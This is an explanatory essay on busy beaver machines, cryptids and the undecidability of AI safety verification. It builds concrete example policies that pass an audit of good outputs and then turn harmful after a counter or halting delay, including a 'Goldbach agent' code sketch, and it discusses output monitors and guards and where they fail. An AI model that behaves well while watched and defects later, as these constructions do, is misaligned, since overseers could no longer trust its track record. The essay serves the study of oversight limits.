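Shawn Ligocki, a busy beaver researcher, introduced the name "cryptid" in October 2023 for machines like this one, whose behaviour follows a known simple rule but whose halting depends on an unsolved mathematical problem. A machine with three states and three symbols, which Ligocki called Bigfoot, prompted the name. Its table takes 41 bits, compared with 58 for Antihydra and 46 for a five-state machine with two symbols. Bigfoot's table is thus shorter than those of machines whose halting the BB(5) proof settles, so open questions do not begin at a single description length.

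Probabilistic arguments like the one above suggest that some cryptids will halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists ten six-state entries that "probviously" (a blend of "probably" and "obviously") halt and nine, including Antihydra, that probviously run forever. It estimates that one more has a 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern and a 2/5 chance of halting.

The ten machines that probably halt match an auditor's worry better than Antihydra does. An observer who expects Antihydra to keep running will most likely be right. A machine that probably halts looks the same to that observer for at least its first 10¹³ steps, which is how far people have simulated every undecided six-state machine, but the observer who expects it to keep running is probably wrong.

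### Finding the rules automatically

Racheline found Antihydra's rule by studying that one machine. In October 2026 Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that searches for such rules automatically, using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system treats each machine as a "grey box". It has access to the tape, the state and the head at every step, but does not analyse the rule table when looking for a rule.

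The system first simulates a machine for five million steps. It compresses each tape into blocks, so that 11 0 11111111 becomes 1² 0 1⁸. It then keeps the 100 most common block patterns, ignoring block lengths. The model writes a short Python function that takes the block lengths and predicts what they will be when the same pattern next occurs. Running the function on the recorded data shows whether its predictions are right.

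In the recorded run of Antihydra, the left-hand row is never empty when the right-hand row has an odd length, so the data contains no sign that the machine can halt. A function fitted to that data would predict a row of length −1 in that case. The model can fill such gaps by starting the machine from any tape, even one the machine might never reach by itself. Antihydra halts when started with an empty left-hand row and a right-hand row of nine 1s, so the model can add the missing rule after trying that tape.

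Only functions that predict every recorded transition correctly move on to the proof stage. The model drafts a proof of each rule, grades the draft and revises it up to four times. A group of Gemini agents then has up to 72 hours to turn the drafts into a Lean proof. They may change the rules, for example by adding a missing case, but not the definition of the machine or its starting configuration. The finished rules must also be complete, so that every configuration they lead to either halts or matches another rule. The guesses therefore came from observing the machine, but the proofs depended on its actual table.

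Dos Santos and colleagues ran this on 1,094 six-state holdouts (machines that nobody had yet shown to halt or to run forever) and on 69 holdouts with more symbols. The first pass picked out 52 candidates, 50 of them with six states. After the full pipeline finished, a more general research system based on Gemini 3.8 Flash worked on the unfinished candidates and produced most of the new results. In total, 26 machines ended up with proved rules. The bbchallenge community had already studied 15 of them. The other 11, all with six states, had no previously documented rules.

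One of the eleven moves between configurations with three numbers, C(a, b, c), which describe the lengths of three rows of 1s:

| Condition | New a | New b | New c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and c both at least 1 | a + 6 | b − 1 | c − 1 |
| b at least 1, c = 0 | a + 3 | 0 | b − 1 |
| b = 0, c at least 2, a even | 2 | a/2 + 3 | c − 2 |
| b = 0, c at least 2, a odd | 5 | (a + 5)/2 | c − 2 |
| b = 0, c = 1, a even | 5 | 2 | a/2 + 1 |
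| b = 0, c = 1, a odd | 2 | 0 | (a + 5)/2 |
| b and c both 0 | **halt** | | |

The machine reaches C(5, 2, 0) after 100 steps, then C(8, 0, 1), C(5, 2, 5), C(11, 1, 4), C(17, 0, 3) and C(5, 11, 1). Anyone can continue the list with pencil and paper. The machine halts if b and c are ever both 0, and nobody knows whether that happens.

Dos Santos and colleagues call the eleven machines cryptids only provisionally. Their definition requires an exact, compact rule and an unknown outcome, while the bbchallenge community also requires reason to think the problem is hard. This extra requirement matters, since a question that nobody had written down before 2026 may be open only because few people have tried to answer it. Some of the 52 candidates have already been solved.

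### How rare undecided machines are

Turing machines with six states and two symbols have 28¹² possible transition tables, or about 2.32 × 10¹⁷. In August 2026, 1,094 holdouts remained, about one undecided machine for every 200 trillion tables, which suggests that such machines are almost impossible to find by accident.

The ratio is a rough guide, mainly because its two numbers count different things. The 2.32 × 10¹⁷ tables include every renamed copy of each machine and every variation in entries it never uses, while the list of holdouts leaves these duplicates out. With five states, removing them cuts the number of tables by a factor of about 350,000 in the same convention. If the factor were the same for six states, there would be one holdout for every 600 million machines. Many of the remaining machines also halt or loop within a few steps, so we would learn little from them about programs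 that do anything complicated.

The number of holdouts also depends on how much work people have put in. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, gave it as 1,618 in October 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that mxdys's list, which counts machines with equivalent behaviour only once, fell from 964 entries on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September, and attributes much of the progress to AI solvers. By 30 October the list was down to 608, or 1,303 with equivalent machines counted separately. An informal count stood at 998. Most holdouts are therefore better described as unfinished work than as known hard problems. Of the 1,094 in August, the community recognised 18 as cryptids.

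The ratio treats every table as equally likely, whereas training favours whatever scores well on its task. Behaviour like Antihydra's could therefore be more or less common among trained policies than among random tables, so the ratio doesn't give the odds that a trained policy would behave this way.

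## What watching a program run can and cannot establish

Watching any Turing machine run, including the Goldbach search, can confirm that it halts but can never by itself confirm that it doesn't. After a billion steps, a machine that runs forever and one that will halt on the next step are both still running.

Seeing the tape sometimes helps show that a machine will never halt. If the tape, the state and the head's position all match an earlier step, the machine is in a loop, because these three things determine everything it does next. But a machine can also run forever without repeating itself. For example, the one-state machine that writes 1s forever has a longer row of them after every step.

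The asymmetry also holds for all machines taken together. A program could work through a list of every Turing machine in rounds, running the first machine for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every machine that halts would do so in some round, so the program could list all the halting machines. No program can list all the machines that never halt, because we could then find out whether any machine halts by waiting to see which list it appeared on, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every machine.

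### An audit length that is always enough

It does not follow that no finite audit can show that a machine runs forever. If the auditor knows that the machine has n states, BB(n) steps are enough by definition. For small machines this is a practical test:

| States | Steps after which a running machine will never halt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

The auditor does not even need the exact number of states. An upper limit will do, because BB(n) never gets smaller as n grows.

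For each machine size, there is an audit length that is enough for all machines of that size, but no single length is enough for all sizes. Whatever length t an auditor picks, somebody can write a machine with t + 1 states that moves right once in each state and halts at step t + 1.

The Goldbach machine has a sufficient audit length too. Aaronson points out that the 27-state version halts within BB(27) steps or not at all, so knowing BB(27) would reduce the conjecture to a finite computation. Google DeepMind's 21-state version lowers the limit to BB(21). But mathematicians can't find BB(21) first and then apply it to the conjecture, because a proof of its value must show that no 21-state machine halts after more steps than that. The Goldbach search is one of those machines, so the proof would itself have to rule out all but finitely many possible counterexamples.

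### Why nobody can use it

No program can compute a safe audit length for every n, even a wastefully long one, because BB(n) eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute.

The proof builds a small machine that runs for a long time. Let f be any computable function, and suppose c states are enough to compute f(n) once n is on the tape. Writing n onto a blank tape takes a number of states roughly proportional to the number of digits in n. A combined machine can write n, compute f(n), idle for more than f(n) steps and then halt. It has c states plus a number that grows only like log n, so for large n it has fewer than n states. Since it runs for more than f(n) steps before halting, BB(n) is larger than f(n) for large n.

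A rule that runs each n-state machine for 2ⁿ steps, and assumes that any machine still running will never halt, fails for every large enough n because some n-state machine halts later. The same is true of any other step limit that a computer could calculate from n.

The trouble starts at six states. Describing how long a six-state machine can run takes a special notation, in which 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. For example, 10↑↑2 is 10¹⁰, or ten billion, and 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine which, according to BusyBeaverWiki, proves that

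BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

The expression is evaluated from right to left. The last part, 10↑↑8.10, is a number between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine (the decimal comes from an extension of the notation to fractional heights). That number is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second tower is the height of a third. BB(6) is larger than the third tower.

In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson describes trying to explain the previous record, a tower of ten million tens, to a journalist. He suggested imagining that many grains of sand, which would fill about that many copies of the observable universe. The two numbers are about the same because dividing a number that large by the number of grains that fit in one universe makes almost no difference to it. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether we measure the run in steps or in years.

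In a comment under Aaronson's post, Shawn Ligocki explained how such small tables can do this. The record machines repeatedly compute a larger number and test its remainder, much as the Collatz rule tests whether a number is odd, and they halt on one of the remainders. The five-state champion multiplies its number on each loop, while an earlier six-state record holder exponentiated it. mxdys's machine does something close to building a tower of exponents, using loops around a binary counter on its tape.

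### A policy that is certain to change

A policy that behaves well until the Goldbach machine halts might behave well forever, because that machine may never halt. A stronger example uses a machine that definitely halts, such as a busy beaver champion, which runs the longest of all halting machines of its size.

Give each of the champion's n states the output "good". Then add one more state with the output "bad", and replace the champion's halt with a move into this new state, which the machine never leaves. With the two-state champion, the result is:

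| State | Output | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 1 R B | 1 L B |
| B | good | 1 L A | 1 R C |
| C | bad | 0 R C | 1 R C |

An observer who sees only the outputs gets "good" six times and "bad" from then on. In general, the policy has n + 1 states and gives BB(n) good outputs, then bad ones forever. With n = 5, the policy has six rows of rules and gives 47,176,870 good outputs. At one output per second, the first bad output comes after about a year and a half.

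No policy with n + 1 states can behave well for longer than this one and then misbehave. If a policy of that size starts in a good state and has at least one bad state, it has at most n good states. Replacing every move into a bad state with a halt turns those good states into an ordinary machine, which halts within BB(n) steps or never halts. An audit of BB(n) + 1 outputs therefore catches every policy with n + 1 states that ever misbehaves, but an audit one output shorter would miss the policy described above.

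mxdys's six-state machine provably halts, so a seven-state policy built on it is certain to turn bad, though only after too many steps for anyone to see it happen. Building such a policy doesn't require knowing which six-state machine runs longest before halting, which is still unknown.

### Which delays matter

That last policy, which turns bad after 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 actions, is also safe to use, because it will have been switched off long before then. A delay can do harm only if it is longer than the audit and shorter than the deployment, and BB(n) grows so fast that the delays it produces are mostly far longer than that.

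Some smaller machines do land in it. BusyBeaverWiki's list of past six-state records contains these:

| Found in | Steps before halting | Delay at a thousand actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | 4,208,824 | 70 minutes |
| January 1990 | 13,122,572,797 | 152 days |
| January 1990 | 8,690,333,381,690,951 | 275,000 years |
| July 2000 | more than 5.36 × 10⁴² | more than 10³² years |

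But a policy can wait for a few months just by counting, so it doesn't need a record-breaking machine. The machine below uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank. It writes k zeros, treats them as a binary number, and keeps adding 1 until the number no longer fits into k digits.

| State | Output | Reads blank | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero 1 to Zero k | good | write 0, right, to the next Zero state, or to Return after the last | never happens | never happens |
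| Return | good | leave blank, left, to Add | leave 0, right, to Return | never happens |
| Add | good | leave blank, left, to Bad | write 1, right, to Return | write 0, left, to Add |
| Bad | bad | leave blank, left, to Bad | never happens | never happens |

Add starts at the last digit. It turns 1s into 0s, carrying to the left, until it reaches a 0, which it turns into a 1. Return then moves the head back to the right end. When all k digits are 1s, Add carries past the left end, reads a blank and goes to Bad.

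Adding 1 to a number that ends in j ones takes 2j + 2 steps. The whole count, including the setup and the final carry, creates a delay of exactly 2ᵏ⁺² − 2 steps. With k = 2, the policy turns bad after 14 good outputs. Each extra digit requires one more state and roughly doubles the delay.

Suppose an audit covers a million actions and the deployment lasts for a billion. Any k from 18 to 27 gives a policy that passes the audit and turns bad during the deployment. These policies have between 21 and 30 states. Only two of the states do the counting, and nearly all the others just write the zeros that determine when it ends.

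Busy beavers don't save any space here either. The number 47,176,870 takes 26 bits to write in binary, whereas the transition table of the five-state champion, which runs for that many steps, takes 46. An ordinary program could store the number and compare it with a counter, or check the date. The delays an auditor has reason to worry about come from plain counting, which involves no uncomputable function or open conjecture.

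### Machines with finite memory

The counter needs k cells of tape, and a Turing machine can always use more. Real computers have finite memory, so a sufficient audit length is easy to calculate for them.

In 1956, Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. When such a machine receives no input, each state has an output and a fixed next state. A state here includes everything in memory, whereas a Turing machine's states leave out the tape. If two of these machines without input, with N₁ and N₂ states, give the same first N₁ + N₂ − 1 outputs, they give the same outputs forever.

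The proof sorts the states of both machines, N₁ + N₂ of them in all, into groups:

- In round 1, states go into the same group if they have the same output.
- In round t, they stay in the same group only if a machine started from either one gives the same first t outputs.

Later rounds can split groups but never merge them. Suppose round t + 1 splits nothing, so that any two states that agree on their first t outputs also agree on their first t + 1. Take two states that are still together after that round. They agree on their first t + 1 outputs, so their next states agree on their first t, and therefore on their first t + 1. This means the original two states agree on their first t + 2 outputs. Round t + 2 therefore splits nothing, and by the same argument neither does any later round.

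If all the states have the same output, the machines agree forever. Otherwise, round 1 makes at least two groups, and each further round adds at least one until the splitting stops for good. There can't be more groups than states, so the splitting is over by round N₁ + N₂ − 1. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that round, they stay together.

*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives a bound for machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. If two such machines with m and n states differ on any word, they differ on one of at most m + n − 2 letters, and no smaller bound holds in general. Reading a word of that length produces m + n − 1 outputs, because each machine gives one before the first letter. *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence* has an example with four and five states and a one-letter alphabet,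 which amounts to having no input because every letter is the same. The two machines first differ on a word of seven letters, the most the bound allows.

A pair of cycles also shows it. One machine repeats four outputs and the other repeats five:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | good | good | good | bad | good | good | good | **bad** |
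| Five states | good | good | good | bad | good | good | good | **good** |

They agree on seven outputs and differ on the eighth, and 4 + 5 − 1 = 8.

An auditor would naturally compare the policy with a one-state machine whose output is always good. The bound is then N outputs, so a policy with N states whose first N outputs are good will produce only good outputs forever. This is because, after N outputs, the policy has either visited all its states or returned to an earlier one and entered a loop, and every output so far has been good.

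Unlike BB(n), this length is computable, but it quickly becomes just as useless. A device with 30 bits of memory has 2³⁰ states, so the audit takes about a billion outputs. A kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, and trained networks use far more memory than that.

The auditor also has to know an upper limit on the size of the memory. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results but that a different experiment could distinguish from it. Untested cases therefore remain a problem even when memory is finite, but knowing how much memory there is limits how many steps it can take to reach them.

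### Predicting the next output

An auditor who cannot be certain might settle for good predictions. In principle, a simple method makes surprisingly few mistakes about an unknown 25-state machine. The auditor runs every possible 25-state table in parallel and, before each step, predicts that the machine will do what most of the remaining tables are about to do, either keep running or halt. After the step, the auditor discards every table that behaved differently from the machine.

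An observer can predict each result by majority vote among the transition tables that fit everything seen so far. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining tables gave that prediction, so at least half are eliminated. The true table always remains because it is never wrong. A 25-state table takes 335 bits to describe, so there are about 2³³⁵ tables and the majority can be wrong at most 335 times, however long the machine runs. The argument works for any observation with two possible results, such as whether the head is reading a 0 or a 1.

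For halting itself, a much simpler method is to predict at every step that the machine will still be running. This is wrong at most once, at the step where the machine halts.

Neither method lets us predict when the mistakes will come. An observer who always predicts "good" is right BB(n) times and then makes one mistake about the start of the delayed change, which is the event the audit was supposed to warn about. A limit on the number of mistakes is useful when each one does little harm and the observer can learn from it, but it helps little if the first one does the damage.

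Ray Solomonoff extended the majority vote to programs of any length. His predictor gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Programs that have been wrong lose their weight, and the probability of the next output depends on the total weight of the programs that predict it. If the shortest program that produces the true sequence is K bits long, the predictor gives that sequence a total weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains that each mistake at least halves the remaining weight, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes.

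Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give a finer version of the bound. At each step, the predictor assigns some probability to outputs other than the true one. Over the whole infinite sequence, these probabilities add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. For K = 335 that is 232, plus a constant that depends on the language in which the programs are written. Covering every program means that no computer can carry out the predictions exactly. Chernov and colleagues point out that it also rules out useful statements about how good the prediction is at any particular time.

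They then ask how many errors are still to come after an observer has seen part of the sequence. Their bound is the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the record, plus the number needed to describe the record's length. If every output is the same large photograph, describing it may take millions of bits, but the first output supplies them all, so very few errors remain. But a clean audit record of a million "good" outputs contains hardly any information about whether a counter is running or where it will stop, so describing the counter takes almost as many bits after seeing the record as before.

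*Logical Induction* (2016) proves a related result about a different kind of predictor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it has more time to compute. For any efficiently generated list of programs that never halt, and any computable rule for setting their deadlines, the probability it assigns to a program halting before its deadline tends to 0 further down the list. This holds even if nobody can prove that the programs run forever. But BB(n), the deadline that would rule out halting altogether, isn't computable, so the theorem doesn't show that the predictor learns that the programs never halt.

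A probability for "never" depends heavily on what the observer assumed before the test. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats each trial as independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts with every value of that chance equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the next trial succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the next k trials all succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). For a policy with a clean record of a million actions, that gives:

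| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next action is good | 99.9999% |
| The next million are all good | 50% |
| The next billion are all good | 0.1% |
| All future actions are good | 0 |

The zero in the last row stays zero after any number of good actions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces it to the starting assumption, which spreads probability over all chances of a good action between 0 and 1 and leaves none for a chance of exactly 1. If the observer instead starts with a 50% belief that the chance is exactly 1, the same million good actions raise the probability of "always good" to 99.9999%. Neither calculation applies to a policy with a counter, because its actions aren't independent trials.

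Laplace illustrated the rule with the sun, which by his reckoning had risen 1,826,213 times. Under the rule, the chance that it won't rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215. He immediately added that this figure was right only for someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises, and that anyone who understood why should be far more confident that it will rise.

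## Turning a halting machine into an agent that misbehaves

A Turing machine running on a blank tape harms nobody, whether or not it halts. Halting is relevant to misbehaviour only if someone builds an agent whose actions depend on the machine.

### The Goldbach agent

The agent below takes one step of the Goldbach machine with every action:

```python
def act(observation):
    goldbach.step()
    if goldbach.halted:
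        return harmful_action(observation)
    return helpful_action(observation)
```

The agent does whatever its helpful part would do until the machine halts, and every action it takes after that does harm. Provided the helpful part is safe, the agent is safe forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Before each action, the agent could restart the machine and run it for one step per action in its history, so it doesn't have to store the machine's tape between actions. This makes it an ordinary policy, whose action depends only on the history. The extra code is short, with 34 bytes for the 21-state table and a few lines to run it.

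As written, the agent poses no danger. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the 27-state machine needs about 10⁷³ steps to get that far, so roughly the first 10⁷³ actions are certain to be helpful. A builder could remove this protection by making the agent check one even number per action, starting just above 4 × 10¹⁸. The agent would still be safe forever if and only if the conjecture is true, but even its first action would depend on a number outside the confirmed range.

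*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a similar program, which opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A gatekeeper has to decide whether to let it run. The program passed every test, with lengths from 10 to 1,000,000 steps, and the longest covered every even number up to 2,000,004. As a control, Pérez-Acle tested a program that opens the safe when it finds a square of at least one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001.

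Only the part of the Collatz conjecture about loops would work equally well, because a search cannot recognise a starting number whose sequence grows without bound. Pérez-Acle suggests that the whole conjecture would.

The same trick works on something as plain as addition:

```python
def add(a, b):
    if goldbach_halts_within(a):   # run the machine for at most a steps
        return a + b - 1
    return a + b
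```

Every call finishes, and anyone can check its answer. But the function adds correctly for every pair of numbers if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Instead of waiting a long time for a machine to halt, someone would have to enter a value of a above about 10⁷³ to see a wrong sum. Nobody distrusts calculators because of this, and the reasons apply to agents as well.

### From one agent to all programs

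The construction works with any Turing machine M in place of the Goldbach machine, and the agent is safe if and only if M never halts.

Suppose somebody had a perfect safety checker, an algorithm that reads the code of any program, always finishes and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe". We could then find out whether any machine M halts:

1. Write the agent that contains M.
2. Give the agent's code to the checker.
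3. If the answer is "safe", M never halts. If it is "unsafe", M halts.

Turing proved that no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so the safety checker cannot exist. Safety is therefore undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Their program runs a machine M on some input and then calls a routine that harms humans. They assume that M can't do harm while it runs, because it has no contact with the outside world. Otherwise, the program might do harm while running M, even if M never halts, and the answer "unsafe" would not tell us whether M halts.

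The checker in this argument can read all the code, so the result doesn't rely on part (d) of the claim, which limits the auditor to outputs.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) sketches a more direct proof. It uses a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. If the checker returns "safe", the program misbehaves, and if it returns "unsafe", the program behaves well, so the checker is wrong either way. The program can contain its own code through the same technique that programmers have long used to write programs that print their own text.

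*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends an impossibility result of this kind to AI systems that judge whether programs enter harmful states. The result requires that the AI doesn't enter such a state itself, because otherwise a program that runs the AI could enter one just by running it.

As with halting, half of the checker's job remains possible: running an unsafe program eventually exposes it, but no procedure can confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle compares this with two other rules that a gatekeeper might enforce:

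| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | no | no |
| Eventually answer every customer | no | no |

A program can leak a secret even when an observer can't confirm the leak. Suppose a program's secret is either 0 or 1. If the secret is 0, the program publishes "0" at once. If the secret is 1, it first runs M and publishes "0" only if M halts. When M never halts, the missing report reveals the secret, but an observer can't distinguish a report that will never come from one that is late.

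### Rice's theorem

The argument works for many properties besides safety. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property.

The proof uses a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. If this silent program lacks the property, we can pick a program Q that has it. For any machine M, we can then build a new program that runs M without any visible action and, if M halts, behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly if M halts, so an algorithm that could detect the property could also solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property instead, we pick a Q that lacks it, and the same argument works except that the new program has the property exactly if M never halts.

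The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can answer by counting them. It also doesn't cover whether a program does harm within 1,000 steps, because two programs can take the same actions at different speeds. An algorithm can answer that question by running the program for 1,000 steps.

Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return. An agent can do harm without returning a result, so *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for the sequence of actions a program takes.

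Researchers dispute how far the theorem applies beyond such precisely defined properties. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to both "display superintelligence" and "harm humans". Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether machines have traits like being intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding such traits isn't necessarily impossible. This dispute doesn't affect the Goldbach agent, because its harmful action is part of its definition.

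### What undecidability leaves open for a single program

These theorems concern infinite classes of programs. A single program is either safe or unsafe, so either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the correct answer for it. The safety of the Goldbach agent is therefore decidable, although it is still an open problem, and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle it.

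For many other agents of the same design, we already know the answer. An agent built on the one-state machine that writes 1s forever is provably safe, and one built on the five-state busy beaver champion provably turns harmful at action 47,176,870. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, but points out that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". Melo and colleagues call "arbitrary" the key word in their own result.

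Some papers move too quickly from a result about a class of programs to a claim about every program in it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a computer that can run any program can also run one that prints "good" forever, and its behavior while running that program is predictable.

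The infinite class can, however, consist of inputs to a single agent. If an agent runs any program a user sends it, no algorithm can determine for every message whether running the program will lead to harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume such an agent, a superintelligent machine that can simulate any Turing machine and receives the state of the world as its input. A coding assistant with access to a terminal comes close to it, apart from limits on time and memory.

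### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

Somebody who wants one safe agent can accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, without having to judge all possible agents. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces infinitely many provably aligned systems without a general checker.

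Gatekeepers of this kind already exist. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which lets an extension run in an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that the recipient's computer can check. Amer and colleagues mention a verified operating-system kernel, whose proof covers that kernel and didn't require a method for judging every other program.

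A gatekeeper that never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one of these safe programs for a given gatekeeper. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. Accepting such a proof would make the program unsafe, so the gatekeeper cannot accept one, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. The program is longer than the gatekeeper by a roughly fixed amount. For four simple gatekeepers of 64 to 409 characters, Pérez-Acle's construction added 938 to 949 characters.

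*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring complexity. It proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity, and it too favours proof-based verification.

Rejecting a safe program sometimes loses nothing. A builder who rejects the Goldbach agent can delete the halting machine and keep the helpful part. If the conjecture is true, the remaining program behaves exactly as the agent would, and if it is false, the remaining program is safer. The hard part is proving that the helpful program is safe, which doesn't depend on Goldbach's conjecture.

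Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricting the class of programs won't help with superintelligence, which needs a general-purpose programming language and takes the whole state of the world as input. The point about language is weak, because a general-purpose language can also express programs that are easy to verify. Their point about the world is better, because a proof of safety needs an exact definition of harm and a description of how the agent's actions cause it, and nobody has these for everything an agent might encounter. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the main difficulty is defining the function that judges an output.

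### Stopping harm without predicting it

When we can recognise the harmful action, we may not need a proof about the agent. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that sees each action before it takes effect and can stop the program. If the rule forbids a fixed list of actions, the monitor can enforce it exactly. It would block the Goldbach agent's first harmful action, if one ever came, without using any facts about primes. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter for models that always finish computing. The filter uses a judge to examine each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one.

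The monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it. It also has to recognise harm from the actions so far, which fails when the harm comes from something the agent hands over, such as a program that somebody else then runs. To decide whether to allow the handover, the monitor would have to predict what the program will do, which is the same undecidable problem. A second monitor watching the new program could still stop its harmful actions.

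Amer and colleagues also study guards that filter a language model's outputs. If the model can produce every possible string, a guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on programs that would do harm. When no such algorithm exists, any guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

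The theorem guarantees infinitely many mistakes, but they can be rare. For any distribution of the model's outputs, some finite list of strings covers at least 99.9% of what it produces. A guard that passes only the permitted strings on this list never lets a forbidden one through, and it blocks a permitted output at most 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues note that rare mistakes can still matter when an attacker chooses the outputs.

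### Deadlines and finite systems

What a program does before a deadline is decidable, because we can run it until then. Whether an output of limited length is forbidden is also decidable, because there are only finitely many such outputs and an exact guard could be a complete list of the forbidden ones. However, Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard from the length limit alone. The guard exists, but we may not be able to tell which one it is, just as we don't know which program halts exactly when the Collatz conjecture is false.

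Pérez-Acle proves that checking whether a program will misbehave before a deadline can take nearly as long as running it until then. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then does the opposite of the verdict in whatever time remains. The gatekeeper can be right about such a program only if it takes nearly all the allotted time. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the one that simulated the program for the full time was ever right. The others included one that simulated it for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. In the worst case, then, a check that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, unless it may sometimes answer "don't know".

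Melo and colleagues make finiteness central to their solution in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (published 2025). Ordinary neural networks stop after a fixed amount of computation. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so an auditor could in principle check them all. In the 2024 version, they warn that putting such a network into a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that the whole system halts. They propose restoring that guarantee with a counter that forces the agent into a final state.

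Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness helps only with one system at a time. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. One such structure is a grid that records the tape of a machine M at each step. A complete run of M fits into a finite grid only if M halts, so "no finite grid records a halting run of M" is true exactly if M never halts. Certifying a property across all finite systems is therefore undecidable, even though an exhaustive search can settle it for each one.

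A company that deploys one system on one set of computers doesn't need a certificate for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-modifying system might turn itself into any of them, and proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether the next modification will preserve safety. The paper concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

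That conclusion again infers something about each program from a result about the whole class. Consider a program that gives the same number in reply to every question, and call a program safe if it always answers and never answers 7. Each modification adds 1 to its answer. A program that starts with 6 becomes unsafe after one modification. One that starts with 8 goes on to answer 9, then 10, and so on, so it clearly stays safe forever even though it never stops changing. The example satisfies the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, which rules out a method that works for all programs but does not rule out proofs about particular ones.

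Agarwal describes a trilemma for auditors. A verifier can't be sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (never reject an aligned one) and fast for every system, but it can be any two. To illustrate the trade-off, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. When applied to parts of the square of different sizes, a fast, sound method certified those covering up to 49% of its area but reached no verdict on those covering 64% or more. This is better evidence of that method's limits than of any general barrier to verification, because an exact solver should easily handle a network this small.

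The argument that a sound and fast verifier must be incomplete also assumes that the verifier learns about the system only from its answers. In Agarwal's example of a system with a hidden threshold, a verifier with access to the parameters could read the threshold directly. This half of the trilemma therefore depends on part (d) of the claim, while the reduction from halting does not.

### Whether training could produce such an agent by accident

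Engineers who need to add two numbers write a + b. They want to understand what their code does, so they have no reason to make it depend on an arbitrary Turing machine. This is why people can verify useful programs even though Rice's theorem applies to the class those programs belong to.

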